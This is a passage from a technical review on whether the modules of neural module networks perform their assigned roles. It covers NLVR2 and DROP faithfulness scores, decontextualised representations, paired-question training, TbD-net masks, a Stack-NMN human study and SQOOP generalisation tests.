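The first three versions differ only in `count`, which sits near the top of every NLVR2 program. Layer-count is the version that also receives visual features. It multiplies each box's feature vector by the probability that the previous module assigned to that box, adds up the results and passes the sum through small neural networks that output a number.

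The `count` module may not need sensible probabilities from `find`. LXMERT computes each box's vector using the sentence and the other boxes, so a single vector may carry some information about how many people are in the picture. In one example, for the sentence "there are three people", `find[people]` gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, and `count` still returned three. Because the answer was right, training would not have corrected `find`.

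Sum-count adds up the probabilities. It has no parameters and takes no visual features as input, so an error in the count propagates directly back to the modules that produced the probabilities. Replacing Layer-count with Sum-count raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28 without extra labels, but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points.

Simple addition has its own problem, though, because the detector often draws several overlapping boxes around one object. If two boxes cover the same dog and `find` gives each a probability of 0.9, Sum-count counts 1.8 dogs. Giving each box 0.5 produces the right count, so training rewards `find` for splitting the probability among the boxes. This kind of incentive arises when the fixed rules don't fit the data. The scoring would then record a miss, because neither box exceeds 0.5, which may be one reason Sum-count has the lowest recall in the table. Low probabilities also add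 up, so twenty boxes at 5% each count as one object.

Graph-count was designed to avoid both problems. It treats the boxes as nodes in a graph and learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones. It has fewer than 300 parameters and, like Sum-count, receives no visual features. F1 stayed at 0.28, while accuracy recovered to 69.6%. So a `count` module can learn something useful without taking over the work of `find` if it has little capacity and receives only probabilities and box positions.

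#### Hiding the rest of the sentence

The next change keeps information about "black" out of the vector for "dogs". Subramanian and colleagues masked every word that a module was not supposed to attend to and had LXMERT compute the module's input from the remaining words, so the only word used for `find[dogs]` was "dogs". They call the results decontextualised representations.

Recall rose from 0.39 to 0.51 and precision fell from 0.37 to 0.29. One would expect recall to rise if some `find` modules had been returning only the black dogs, because they would now return the others as well. In one example, for the sentence "the llamas in both images are eating", the ordinary `find[llamas]` selected no llamas, presumably because it selected only eating llamas and there were none. The decontextualised version found the llamas.

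The change lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Context is often legitimately useful, for example in showing which sense of an ambiguous word is meant. LXMERT was also trained on whole sentences, so isolated words are probably unfamiliar input. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two problems from the effect of removing a shortcut.

#### Showing `find` and `filter` what to return

The remaining improvement came from direct supervision. Before training on NLVR2, the team trained `find` and `filter` on GQA, a large dataset of real photographs with generated questions and programs. They used only questions such as "Are there any red cars?", whose programs need only these two modules and an existence check. The photographs come with labelled objects, so the team could work out what each module should return. A detector box counted as a positive example if its overlap with a correct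 object exceeded 0.75, and as a negative example if it was below 0.25. The modules learned from both these labels and the answers.

After pretraining, the modules were trained on NLVR2 using answers alone, so they could drift from the roles they had begun to learn. Pretraining still raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy.

Combining pretraining with decontextualised words raised F1 to 0.47, which is 0.19 above plain Graph-count. Decontextualised words alone added 0.05 and pretraining alone added 0.08. The combined gain is probably more than the sum of the two because each method addresses a different problem. Pretraining can teach `find` what a dog looks like, but if the word "black" is still available to it, later training on answers can teach it to look for black dogs again. Decontextualised words remove access to "black" but don't help `find` recognise dogs.

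Subramanian and colleagues compared the combined version with Layer-count by running 100,000 trials in which they randomly swapped the two models' scores on individual examples. Fewer than one trial in a thousand produced a difference as large as the observed one.

### How firm the image figures are

The exact numbers depend heavily on the scoring method. Besides the main method, which averages over examples, the team tried three others. One pools all the boxes before computing precision and recall. Another gives equal weight to every occurrence of a module and treats the two photographs in each example separately. The last penalises a selected box only if it doesn't touch any correct object.

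| Scoring of F1 | Layer-count | Sum-count | Graph-count | with decont. words | with pretraining | with both | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over examples | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Pooled boxes | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Average over occurrences | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Near misses forgiven | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

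In every row, the combined version ranks first, Layer-count ranks last, and combining the two parts adds more than the sum of what each adds alone. The order in between is less certain. With averaging over occurrences, Sum-count scores higher than every version except the combined one, so the table doesn't show whether Graph-count is more or less faithful than Sum-count.

The best version scores about half of the possible maximum by the main method and about 70% when near misses are not penalized. Much of its apparent unfaithfulness therefore comes from boxes that were in roughly the right place.

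The change in score also varied among the four kinds of module. Between Layer-count and the combined version, `find` improved from 0.12 to 0.52, `filter` from 0.20 to 0.41 and `with-relation` from 0.37 to 0.47, while `relocate` fell from 0.27 to 0.21. The lack of supervision during pretraining does not fully explain this drop, because `with-relation` had none either. `relocate` also has to locate small things such as tongues and spots. Its correct boxes cover 7% of the picture on average, compared with 19% for `find`, and even perfect use of the detector's boxes would give it only 0.75.

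#### Separating drift from poor eyesight

Rolls of toilet paper (0.22) and barbells (0.29) scored poorly, as did safety pins, which again suggests weak recognition of rare objects. Some low scores also come from the annotations, because nobody can draw a definite box around water, grass or the ground. Modules that locate these score badly regardless of their output.

The comparisons between versions help separate drift from inability. Replacing Layer-count or hiding the rest of the sentence adds no pictures of dogs and no labels, so neither change should have helped much if the low scores were only due to a lack of examples. The rise from 0.11 to 0.28, and perhaps the further rise to 0.33, must therefore come mostly from changes in what training requires of each module. The gain from pretraining is harder to interpret because labelled boxes both define a module's role and teach it to recognise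 more objects.

"Drift" may also wrongly suggest that a module has moved from one function to another. The Layer-count `find[people]` produced meaningless probabilities and seems to have served no function, because `count` could work without it.

Some of the programs encouraged drift as well. The team generated programs for 26,311 training examples automatically from step-by-step breakdowns written by crowdworkers, and some are needlessly complicated. The sentence "the right image contains a brown dog with its tongue extended" became a program that does the following:

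1. It finds the brown dogs.
2. It finds the brown dogs again, moves to their tongues and keeps the exposed ones.
3. It uses `with-relation` to keep the brown dogs from step 1 that are "with" the tongues from step 2.
4. It checks whether any of these are in the right-hand image.

If step 2 works, an exposed tongue already implies a brown dog with its tongue out, so `with-relation` has almost nothing to add. It can learn to pass its input through, and training will reward this. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that programs like this make learning harder because they use modules in degenerate ways. The program language cannot express some other sentences, such as one about two "virtually identical trifle desserts". Supplying the programs in advance removes the parser's mistakes but not those in the supplied programs.

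#### Whether later steps use a correct output

A good score for `find` doesn't show that the answer depended on its output, especially under Layer-count. Because Sum-count and Graph-count receive only the probabilities (and, for Graph-count, the box positions), a high score is stronger evidence of that dependence in systems that use them. This narrow interface also helped raise the score.

### What the text modules returned

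The text system used BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn the question and passage into vectors. In the next table, answer F1 measures the word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, from 0 to 100. The other two columns use the logarithmic score, where lower is better.

| Version | Answer F1 | All modules | `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trained without example programs* | | | |
| with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
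| without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| *Trained with example programs* | | | |
| no module supervision | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| with module supervision | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

#### The catch-all module

DROP contains questions that no combination of the named modules can answer. For these, Subramanian and colleagues added an `extract-answer` module, which predicts the answer directly from the question and passage. A program may consist of this module alone.

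Removing the module improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 by 2.7 points. Faithfulness scores improved for every kind of module in the breakdown. When the parser chose the removed module for a question, the named modules got no training from that question. Training with it also led BERT to do more of the reasoning internally, so the vectors passed to the named modules already contained many of the results those modules were meant to compute.

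This is the text counterpart of Layer-count. In both systems, a flexible component with access to the raw input improved the answers and made the other modules less faithful.

#### A few noisy labels

Module supervision improved the faithfulness score from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and answer F1 from 65.3 to 65.7. The labels came from a method in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (2019), which introduced the original version of this text system. The method uses hand-written rules to guess what `find-num` and `find-date`, the modules that pick out numbers and dates, should return. For the question "how many yards was the shortest goal?", `find-num` should return the lengths of *all* the goals so that the next module can select the shortest. Training on answers alone encourages `find-num` to return only the shortest length.

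In the original system, these labels were noisy and covered only 5% of the training questions. Yet the benefit in the 2020 test extended to modules without labels of their own, with `find` improving from 13.7 to 7.6 and `filter` from 16.9 to 10.7. This makes sense because `find-num` works on whatever the earlier modules pass to it, so it can't return the lengths of all the goals if `find` has picked out only one.

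Examples of correct programs gave no such benefit. The model trained with these examples but without module supervision has the worst faithfulness score in the table, worse than both models that learned their programs from answers. The models may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the examples did harm, but they weren't enough to make the modules carry out the programs correctly.

#### The puzzle of the missing sorting modules

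The remaining row gives results for a system without modules for sorting and comparing. If no other module can choose the longest touchdown, `find[touchdown]` has to do so for the system to answer correctly. Subramanian and colleagues write that without these modules faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4".

The score of 8.4 is weak evidence either way, because the paper doesn't name the baseline for its comparison. The score is worse than the 6.5 of the model with module supervision but better than the 11.2 of the model without it. The paper's conclusion holds only if the model without sorting modules also had module supervision. If it had none, removing the modules made the rest *more* faithful. The original table also gives this model a score for the minimum and maximum modules, with no explanation of how they were scored in a model trained without them. Gupta (2021), *Learning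 to Compositionally Reason over Natural Language*, a doctoral thesis by one of the paper's lead authors, repeats the figures and wording.

The idea behind the test is still plausible. The team shows a passage in which a `find[touchdown run]` trained without sorting modules misses a two-yard touchdown. *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* (2020) provides clearer evidence from a related design, in which the model chooses a weighted mix of modules for each phrase. The full model has one flexible visual module and three simple ones, two of which are fixed formulas for the intersection and union of two sets. When the researchers removed those two, the visual module also took on intersection and union, and accuracy on CLEVR fell only from 99.1% to 98.9%. The paper calls the smaller model harder to interpret for this reason, but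 it describes the change without scoring each module.

### Reusing the annotations

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, reused the DROP annotations to test a method that needs no labels for module outputs. It relies on questions that share part of their program. "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?" both begin with `find[field goal]`, so on the same passage the two calls should return the same thing. An extra training term penalises any difference between the two outputs p and q:

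KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The term is zero when the outputs are identical.

The two calls can return different outputs because BERT's vector for "field goal" also reflects the rest of the question. Gupta and colleagues found that, for questions like the first, an ordinary NMN selected the shortest field goal straight away. The image system dealt with this problem by hiding the other words, whereas the paired method leaves them visible and penalises `find` when they affect its output.

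The team found 7,018 natural question pairs in the training data, generated some paired questions with a language model, and built others from templates. For example, a template turns "Who kicked the longest field goal?" into "What were the field goals?". The new question needs no answer because the extra term only compares module outputs.

The overall faithfulness score, where lower is better, improved from 46.3 to 13.0, and answer F1 rose from 70.3 to 73.5. These faithfulness scores aren't comparable with the 11.2 and 6.5 reported in 2020, because the later study used a different selection of questions and seems to have combined the modules' scores differently. Its overall score of 46.3 can't be an average of the scores it lists for each kind of module, since the highest of those is 30.6. In the 2020 results, the overall score falls within the range of the separate scores.

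The scores for `find` are easier to compare, at least roughly, because the baselines are close, at 13.7 in 2020 and 14.3 in 2021. Module supervision lowered the first to 7.6, and paired training lowered the second to 4.4. Paired training is therefore at least in the same range as direct labels, though only a test on the same data could show which works better.

#### Which pairs are enough

A further experiment shows why some pairs help much more than others. Gupta and colleagues trained only on questions asking for a maximum, a minimum or a count.

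| Constructed pairs for | Answer F1, min and max questions | Answer F1, count questions | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| max and min | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| max and count | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| max, min and count | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Without pairs, the system answered most minimum and maximum questions well and most count questions badly. The paper's explanation is that `find` had learned to return only the longest or shortest item when the question asked for one. That works for superlatives, but it does not teach `find` to collect every field goal, as `count` requires.

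Pairs for maximum and count questions hardly improved faithfulness. `find` can satisfy the consistency term by returning the longest field goal both for "Who kicked the longest field goal?" and for the constructed question "What were the field goals?", even though both outputs are wrong. Adding pairs for minimum questions prevents this, because the output for the constructed question must then also agree with the output for "How many yards was the shortest field goal?", and no single field goal answers both the maximum and minimum questions.

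This is close to what the theory of reasoning shortcuts predicts for tasks that share concepts, as long as `find` is the same function in all of them. Contextualised representations had made `find` differ between tasks, and the consistency term partly reverses this.

### Supervision without scores

Later work has more often supervised modules than scored them. Aissa, Ferecatu and Crucianu (2023), in *Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning*, trained an NMN on GQA with two kinds of guidance. One penalises each module for departing from its correct output. The other sometimes replaces a module's input with the correct one, so that the module can learn its own step while earlier modules still make mistakes. These replacements become rarer as training goes on.

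When the target was the best-matching detector box, accuracy was 59.8% with output guidance alone, 54.8% with input guidance alone and 63.0% with both. A looser rule for matching boxes raised the combined figure to 63.2%. Aissa and colleagues had the correct outputs needed to score many of the modules for faithfulness, but they evaluated the system by its answers and a few plotted examples. The modules probably became more faithful, because training rewarded faithfulness, but by how much is unknown.

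One of their examples suggests some caution. The system first selects a skateboard and then looks for something white. The skateboard isn't white, so attention moves to a white building. They present this as a demonstration that the reasoning can be followed. But a `filter` that receives only a skateboard should return nothing, because its job is to remove objects from the set it is given. The plot shows the boxes with the highest values, so the building could appear there even if its value was low, and in that case the module may have behaved properly. Scoring the module's output against annotations would have settled whether it did.

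The system also used LXMERT's contextualised features, which raised accuracy by about 12 points over features computed separately for words and images. That gain is a strong reason for designers to keep the context that gives one module access to another's instructions.

Labels for module outputs can be wrong. *Detection-based Intermediate Supervision for Visual Question Answering* (2023) criticises earlier supervision on GQA because it accepts only the objects on the path from which the dataset's question was generated. Other objects may fit a step equally well. If a picture contains three dogs and the labels for `find[dogs]` include only one, training penalises the module for correctly finding the other two.

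*Found a Reason for me?* (2021) scored attention against labelled boxes for the modular Stack-NMN and for MAC, a network that repeats one general-purpose reasoning step. MAC's best F1 for overlap with the boxes was 19.7 out of 100, and a redesigned version reached 36.1 without losing accuracy. The boxes, from GQA, mark objects belonging to the question or the answer as a whole, so the scores measure whether the network attended to relevant objects, not whether each step did its own part.

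Using fewer learned modules can also limit drift. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021) trains on DROP from answers alone but executes operations such as arithmetic symbolically. Its arithmetic can't drift, though the model must still learn which numbers to feed into it. The review *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (2021) presents the remedies of 2020 as a trade-off in which restricting the modules limits what they can learn and supervising them requires more annotation. The text results weaken the second point, since a small number of noisy, automatically generated labels helped considerably and paired questions needed no labels.

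No later study appears to have rescored trained modules on the NLVR2 annotations, so 0.47 remains the best image result by that measure. The system that achieved it used an older encoder and only 36 boxes per picture. Stronger vision models would probably do much better on safety pins, but they would not by themselves stop a `count` module from doing the work of `find`. Better contextualised representations may even make this harder to prevent, because they may encode more of the sentence in each word.

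Later attempts to score intermediate steps use vision-language models that write out their own reasoning. *V-REX* (2025) notes that most visual reasoning benchmarks still measure only the final answer, and it also scores the answers to a chain of smaller questions. *Visual Reasoning Tracer* (2025) requires a model to mark the exact pixels of the objects that each written step refers to. This resembles the 2020 box test with finer outlines, but the model chooses its own steps, so no step has a role assigned in advance that it could depart from.

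## Inspecting intermediate outputs and asking people to judge them

In 2018, two years before Subramanian and colleagues scored modules against annotations, two groups built module networks whose steps a person could check by looking. One group let its modules pass each other only simple pictures. The other showed people the steps and measured how well they understood them. Both groups worked mainly with CLEVR's computer-rendered shapes.

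### Modules that pass only masks

In *Transparency by Design*, Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018) kept the program generator and list of operations from Johnson and colleagues' 2017 system but redesigned the modules. In the older system, every module outputs a full feature map, which nobody can read directly. In the new one, called a TbD-net, any module that locates something outputs only a mask, a grid over the picture with one number between 0 and 1 in each cell. A person can view this mask as a heat map.

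Suppose the system has to name the colour of a cube to the right of a large metal sphere. A chain of `attention` modules narrows a mask over the image to the large metal sphere. `relate[right]` moves the mask to everything right of that sphere, another `attention` module keeps only the cube, and `query[color]` reads off its colour. Each `attention` module multiplies the image features by the mask it receives, cell by cell, and passes the result through a small network to produce the next mask. The first module in a chain receives a mask of all ones.

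The mask limits drift partly because it holds few numbers. The image features fill a 14 × 14 grid with 128 numbers per cell, or 25,088 numbers, while a mask has 196. A module could still encode extra information in the exact cell values, but far less than a feature map could hold.

Modules also have to use the mask. Mascharka and colleagues point out that in some earlier designs attention was optional, so a network could learn to ignore the region it had just picked out. Here, a mask value of zero wipes out the features in that cell. If `attention[metal]` drops an object, the next `attention` module cannot bring it back, so the mistake is likely to cost a correct answer and training will push against it. (The `same` module, which finds objects sharing a property with the selected one, has to see the whole picture. It copies the features at the mask's brightest cell and compares them with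 every other cell.)

The `and` and `or` modules compute the minimum and maximum of two masks, as in the 2017 system of Hu and colleagues. Because these operations are fixed, they discourage the modules below them from inverting their masks.

The remaining choice is how a module turns its raw scores into a mask. Many networks used a spatial softmax, which makes all the cells add up to 1. A single car can get the full 1, but two cars get a half each, so the same number means different things in different pictures. A picture without cars must still have a total of 1. Later modules would have to learn to correct for this in addition to doing their assigned jobs. TbD-nets instead use a sigmoid, which maps each cell's score to a value between 0 and 1 independently of the other cells. Two cars can then both get values near 1, and a picture without cars can have values near 0 everywhere.

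The design also prevents information about the rest of the question from reaching a module through contextualised representations. Each property has its own `attention` module, whose only inputs are image features and a mask. Because `attention[metal]` receives no words, it has no direct information that the question goes on to ask about cubes. This probably also explains why counting is less of a problem here than in Layer-count. The `query` modules do the counting, and they also receive image features, but only the mask specifies *what* to count.

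The drawback is a fixed vocabulary, which suits CLEVR much better than photographs. The last steps also stay opaque, because `query` and `compare` output feature maps that people cannot view as masks.

### What the masks revealed

The first TbD-net answered 98.7% of CLEVR's test questions correctly, but its masks had a faint haze over the background. Mascharka and colleagues suggest that `query` modules had learned to ignore the background, since it contains no objects. The haze therefore caused no errors, so the training loss did not penalize it. The researchers added a small penalty proportional to the sum of the mask values, which removed most of the haze. The masks also showed that the grid was too coarse to separate objects close together, so the researchers doubled its resolution to 28 × 28.

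To measure the effect, they generated 1,000 scenes with 10,000 questions and checked how often the centre of mass of an attended region fell on the right object.

| Version | Answer accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| With penalty | 98.5% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| With penalty and finer grid | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The precision of 0.41 mostly reflects how the background was counted rather than bad drift. When only objects are counted, the original model already had a precision of 0.95. The penalty made the masks much easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy. The gain in accuracy came with the finer grid.

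These are very good scores for modules trained only on correct programs and answers, without labelled masks. The NLVR2 modules that reached an F1 of 0.47 were also trained with correct programs, but the two results aren't comparable because CLEVR has only a handful of shapes, colours and materials, and a centre of mass is easier to get right than a box. The measurement also covers only the `attention` modules. For `relate` and `same`, the evidence is a few example pictures.

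Another test showed that such a score may not hold when scenes differ from those used in training. In CoGenT, a variant of CLEVR, every cube in the training scenes is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. After training on these scenes, `attention[cube]` missed a cyan cube and put some of its attention on a brown cylinder. The network identified shapes correctly with probability 0.90 when the shapes had their training colours, and 0.22 when the colours were swapped. For identifying colours, the probabilities were 0.91 and 0.84.

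So `attention[cube]` had learned something closer to "cube in one of the usual colours". On scenes like those in training, this gives nearly the same masks as the intended role, so neither a person nor a score could tell the two apart. Once the colours changed, the masks made the fault easy to see and showed that `attention[brown]` did not share it.

### Why gradient pictures are a poor substitute

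Johnson and colleagues could not display their modules' outputs as masks, so they drew pictures from gradients. These pictures are bright wherever a small change in the features would change the answer scores a lot. Their published examples use the network's last feature map, just before the final classifier, and illustrate the steps of a question by running progressively longer programs. Mascharka and colleagues accept that such pictures can be reasonable near the end of a network, but found them unreliable for modules in the middle of a program.

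In one example, an intermediate module has to attend to a brown cylinder. Replacing a later module that queries colour with one that queries size also changed the intermediate module's gradient picture. The intermediate module's output can't have changed, because the network runs forwards and later modules don't affect earlier ones.

Write h for the module's output and g for everything that comes after it, so that the answer score is g(h). The picture shows the size of ∂g/∂hᵢ at each location i, and this depends on g. The simplest case is a later stage that just takes a weighted sum:

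g(h) = Σ wᵢhᵢ, so ∂g/∂hᵢ = wᵢ.

Here h has dropped out, so the picture would show only the later stage's weights, not the intermediate module's output. Real modules are nonlinear, so a real picture mixes the two, and a viewer cannot separate them.

Unlike masks, gradient pictures give a hint of what the answer is sensitive to. A mask shows a module's output but not how much the later modules used it.

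### Soft programs and a stack of masks

Hu, Andreas and colleagues proposed the other 2018 design in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*. They wanted a network that could learn its own programs without examples of correct ones. Their 2017 system had to pick one module at each step, and its accuracy on CLEVR dropped to 69.0% without example programs.

At each step, Stack-NMN runs all its modules rather than picking one. A controller reads the question and gives each module a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and the system averages the modules' results by weight. The whole model can therefore be trained from answers alone. It reached 93.0% accuracy without example programs and 96.5% with them.

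The modules share a memory that works like a stack of plates, where each module takes its inputs from the top and puts its result back on top. Comparing two objects might go as follows:

1. `find` puts a mask for the first object on the stack.
2. `find` puts a mask for the second object on top of it.
3. `compare` takes both masks off and produces an answer.

Each module outputs its own updated copy of the stack, Aₘ, and the next step starts from the weighted average Σ wₘAₘ. The stack holds only masks, so this interface is about as narrow as in a TbD-net. The text input is less restricted. The controller determines which words each module attends to, but the vectors for those words also encode their context, so the highlighted words don't show everything the module received.

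A soft program might also mix modules so evenly that a step has no single role to be faithful to, for example if the step were half `find` and half `transform` (the module that moves attention to a related place). In practice, a typical step put over 98% of its weight on one module, even without example programs. When Hu and colleagues forced each step to use only its top module, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.0% without example programs, and from 96.5% to 94.8% with them. The blend was therefore unnecessary for most answers, but a few depended on weights that a display of the top module leaves out.

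### Asking people what the steps reveal

Researchers had often called module networks interpretable, but Hu and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this on people. They ran one on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They compared their module network with MAC, the network that repeats one general-purpose step. MAC also attends to words and image regions at each step, but it has no named modules.

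In the first part, workers saw 200 examples from each model, with the attention at every step and the final answer. They rated how clearly they understood what the model was doing, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second part, the final answer was hidden, and workers had to predict from the steps whether the model would get the question right. Each model had failed on half of its examples, so guessing would score 50%.

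| Model | Clarity (1–4) | Correct predictions of success or failure | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, with example programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, without example programs | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

Stack-NMN's advantage over MAC in clarity is large, at about 0.9 to 1.0 points on a four-point scale. Its advantage in prediction is small and may not exist. The better Stack-NMN version beat MAC by 6 percentage points, or 12 more correct predictions out of 200. A rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −4 to +16 points, and it would be wider if some workers judged many examples. Only the Stack-NMN version without example programs was clearly better than guessing.

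People were worst at predicting the failures of the model they found clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that a model trained to imitate expert programs may display an intuitive program that isn't how it actually solves the problem. That would be the kind of role drift that makes a readable program dangerous. But the 8-point gap between the two versions of Stack-NMN is also within the range of chance, so the study doesn't establish that this happens.

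Some of the results could have more ordinary explanations. MAC took 12 steps for every question, more than Stack-NMN's average, so people had more to read. Stack-NMN's display also included module names, and a step labelled `find` looks clearer than an unlabelled one, whether or not the module finds anything. The prediction results were based on each model's own failures, and a model that fails on 1% of questions may fail in subtler ways than one that fails on 7%.

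A clarity rating mainly tests whether the display makes sense to the viewer. Sensible-looking steps can earn a high rating even if the answer didn't depend on them. Predicting failures from the steps is a stronger test, because it requires that bad-looking steps tend to accompany wrong answers, but this is still only a correlation. Workers might also do better than chance by noticing that a question is long or a scene is crowded. A group that saw the questions and images without the steps would have shown how much of the 62.5% came from such cues.

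Neither part of the study checks whether a given module performed its assigned role. Subramanian and colleagues cite the Stack-NMN paper as an example of work that examined module outputs only qualitatively.

### What later studies of people add

More recent experiments support the distrust of ratings. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A highlight marked the part of the curve that the AI supposedly used, and the researchers positioned it to overlap the true part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They used curves rather than images so that people could not rely on what they already knew.

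With fully correct highlights, people predicted 69% of the decisions, and 59% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the highlights had 55% overlap with the correct ones, people predicted 52.5% of the decisions, which is close to guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood. Averaged over the conditions, no rating had a correlation above 0.24 with prediction accuracy. Accurate prediction was also limited evidence of understanding, since only 12 of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the decisions with correct highlights could describe the rule.

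Written explanations can mislead people. In *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), people read a vision-language model's answers and explanations without seeing the images. Half of the answers were wrong. People accepted 61% of the wrong answers and rejected only 14% of the right ones. When the researchers added a score based on whether the explanation matched the image and ruled out other answers, acceptance of wrong answers fell to 45%, and overall accuracy (excluding "unsure" responses) rose from 59% to 70%.

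People seem to judge a step better when they can compare it with the picture themselves. In a small study in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (2025), participants judged that 72.8% of the regions a model pointed to matched its description of them. They rated the helpfulness of correct regions at 3.81 out of 5 and of incorrect ones at 2.26. Ratings can therefore reflect whether a step is correct when people can check it, but these participants checked where the model pointed, not whether its answer depended on those regions.

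*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about scanned documents and is designed so that each answer depends on the location it predicts. The system produces a heat map of relevant areas, draws a box around the answer, and then reads the answer from the cropped box alone. TbD-net also forces the use of its mask, but less strictly.

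Seventeen people tested the explanations on 204 examples. Using only the visual explanations, they recovered the correct answer 88% of the time when the system had been right and 15% of the time when it had been wrong. This gap is much larger than in the Stack-NMN study, though reading a word inside a box is easier than following a chain of masks. The restriction also lowered accuracy. On the larger of two benchmarks, the system answered 61% of questions exactly right, compared with 80% for a similar model that could see the whole page.

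The heat map has no such guarantee, because the image features remain available to the next step whatever the map contains. The researchers therefore tested whether the system used the map by blanking the relevant part of it, which lowered accuracy on the other benchmark from 33.5% to 28.1%. Blanking the image features in the same region as well lowered it to 17.5%. The system did use the map, but it could also get much of the information it needed directly from the features.

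*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of test to four general-purpose multimodal models. The model specifies a change to the image, such as a highlight or an extra line, a separate program draws it, and the model continues from the new image. In one condition, the researchers returned a natural-looking but wrong drawing. Accuracy on 3D scenes fell by about 14 percentage points on average, while overall accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 points, depending on the model.

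They also had a language model read each original transcript and rate whether the later reasoning used the drawing. On 3D scenes, wrong drawings did more harm where the rated use was higher, lowering accuracy by 3.5 points where it was lowest and 15.5 where it was highest. On flat diagrams and real-world images, this link was weaker or inconsistent. Although wrong drawings could mislead the models, only one of the four was more accurate with correct drawings than when it planned the same changes without drawing them.

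## Generalisation tests as indirect evidence

Few datasets have the annotations needed to score module outputs, but testing a system on new combinations of familiar parts requires only questions and answers. If `find[dogs]` returns all the dogs in every program, and the other modules also perform their assigned roles, a program that combines them in a new way should still work. Researchers call this success systematic generalisation. Failure suggests that some module has learned a function that works only for the combinations in its training data.

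A model can fail a generalisation test for reasons other than modules departing from their roles, such as a wrong program or a module that does its own job badly. Success doesn't prove that the modules keep their roles either. An inverted `find` and a `count` that has adapted to it still give the right number in any program that passes the output of `find` directly to `count`.

### New pairs of familiar objects

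*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset called SQOOP to test module networks in this way. Each image shows five letters or digits in random positions, and each question asks whether X stands in relation R to Y, as in "Is A left of B?". With 36 objects and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. The training set pairs each X with only k of the possible objects Y, and the test set uses the rest. At k = 1, a model trains on 144 questions and is tested on the other 4,896. Every training set has a million examples, so only the variety of questions changes with k.

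Both objects named in a question always appear in the image. When the answer to "Is A left of B?" is no, the image also shows A to the left of some other object, and some other object to the left of B. A model therefore has to find both objects and compare their positions.

At k = 1, X determines Y. If every training question that starts with A ends with B, a module that receives only the word "A" can learn to detect B as well. It will answer all the training questions correctly but fail on "Is A left of C?".

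The module networks in the study have three modules of the same generic design, which receive the words X, Y and R respectively. In the tree layout, the X and Y modules each receive the image, and the R module combines their outputs. In the chain layout, the X module receives the image and passes its output to the Y module, which passes its output to the R module. The third layout is a chain in which every module also receives the image.

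The tree networks answered almost every question correctly, even at k = 1. The chain networks were barely better than chance at k = 1 and still failed badly at k = 18, although they learned the task easily when training covered every pair. Five chain networks trained at k = 1 hardly agreed with one another on the test questions, so they seem to have been guessing rather than following a shared wrong rule.

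Giving each module in the chain access to the image raised the chain's accuracy to about the level of networks without named modules. Of those networks, MAC had an error rate of 13.7% at k = 1, and FiLM, in which the question rescales the image features layer by layer, had an error rate of 34.7%. Both had error rates below 1% when training covered every pair.

The difference between the tree and the chain lies in what each module receives. In the tree, the module for "A" receives only the image, so a new question doesn't change its output. Only the R module receives something new, a pairing of two familiar outputs. In the chain, the module for Y receives the output of the module for X, and at k = 1 it has been trained with about one X on average.

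The tree also benefits from reuse, because a module's behaviour depends on its word and not its position. The module for "A" is the same function on either side of the relation. At k = 1, partners are chosen at random, so any given object has a probability of (34/35)³⁵, or about 36%, of never appearing on the right. The tree can still handle these objects because it has learned them on the left.

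Even the tree allows the module for "A" to look for B too. Training evidently avoided this, since testing on the new pairs would have revealed it. But the modules pass each other full feature maps, and Bahdanau and colleagues did not score the modules' outputs. The three modules could do just as well on this test by using an encoding that only they share as by using a clear map of where the A is.

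### Letting training choose the layout and the words

After picking the tree themselves, the researchers had the system learn whether to use the tree or the chain, following the 2017 approach of Hu and colleagues. The system has a trainable probability of using the tree and averages the two layouts' answers, weighted by that probability. Bahdanau and colleagues tried two module designs. In the Residual design, each word supplies all of its module's parameters. In the Find design, all modules share most parameters, and the word only rescales their activity.

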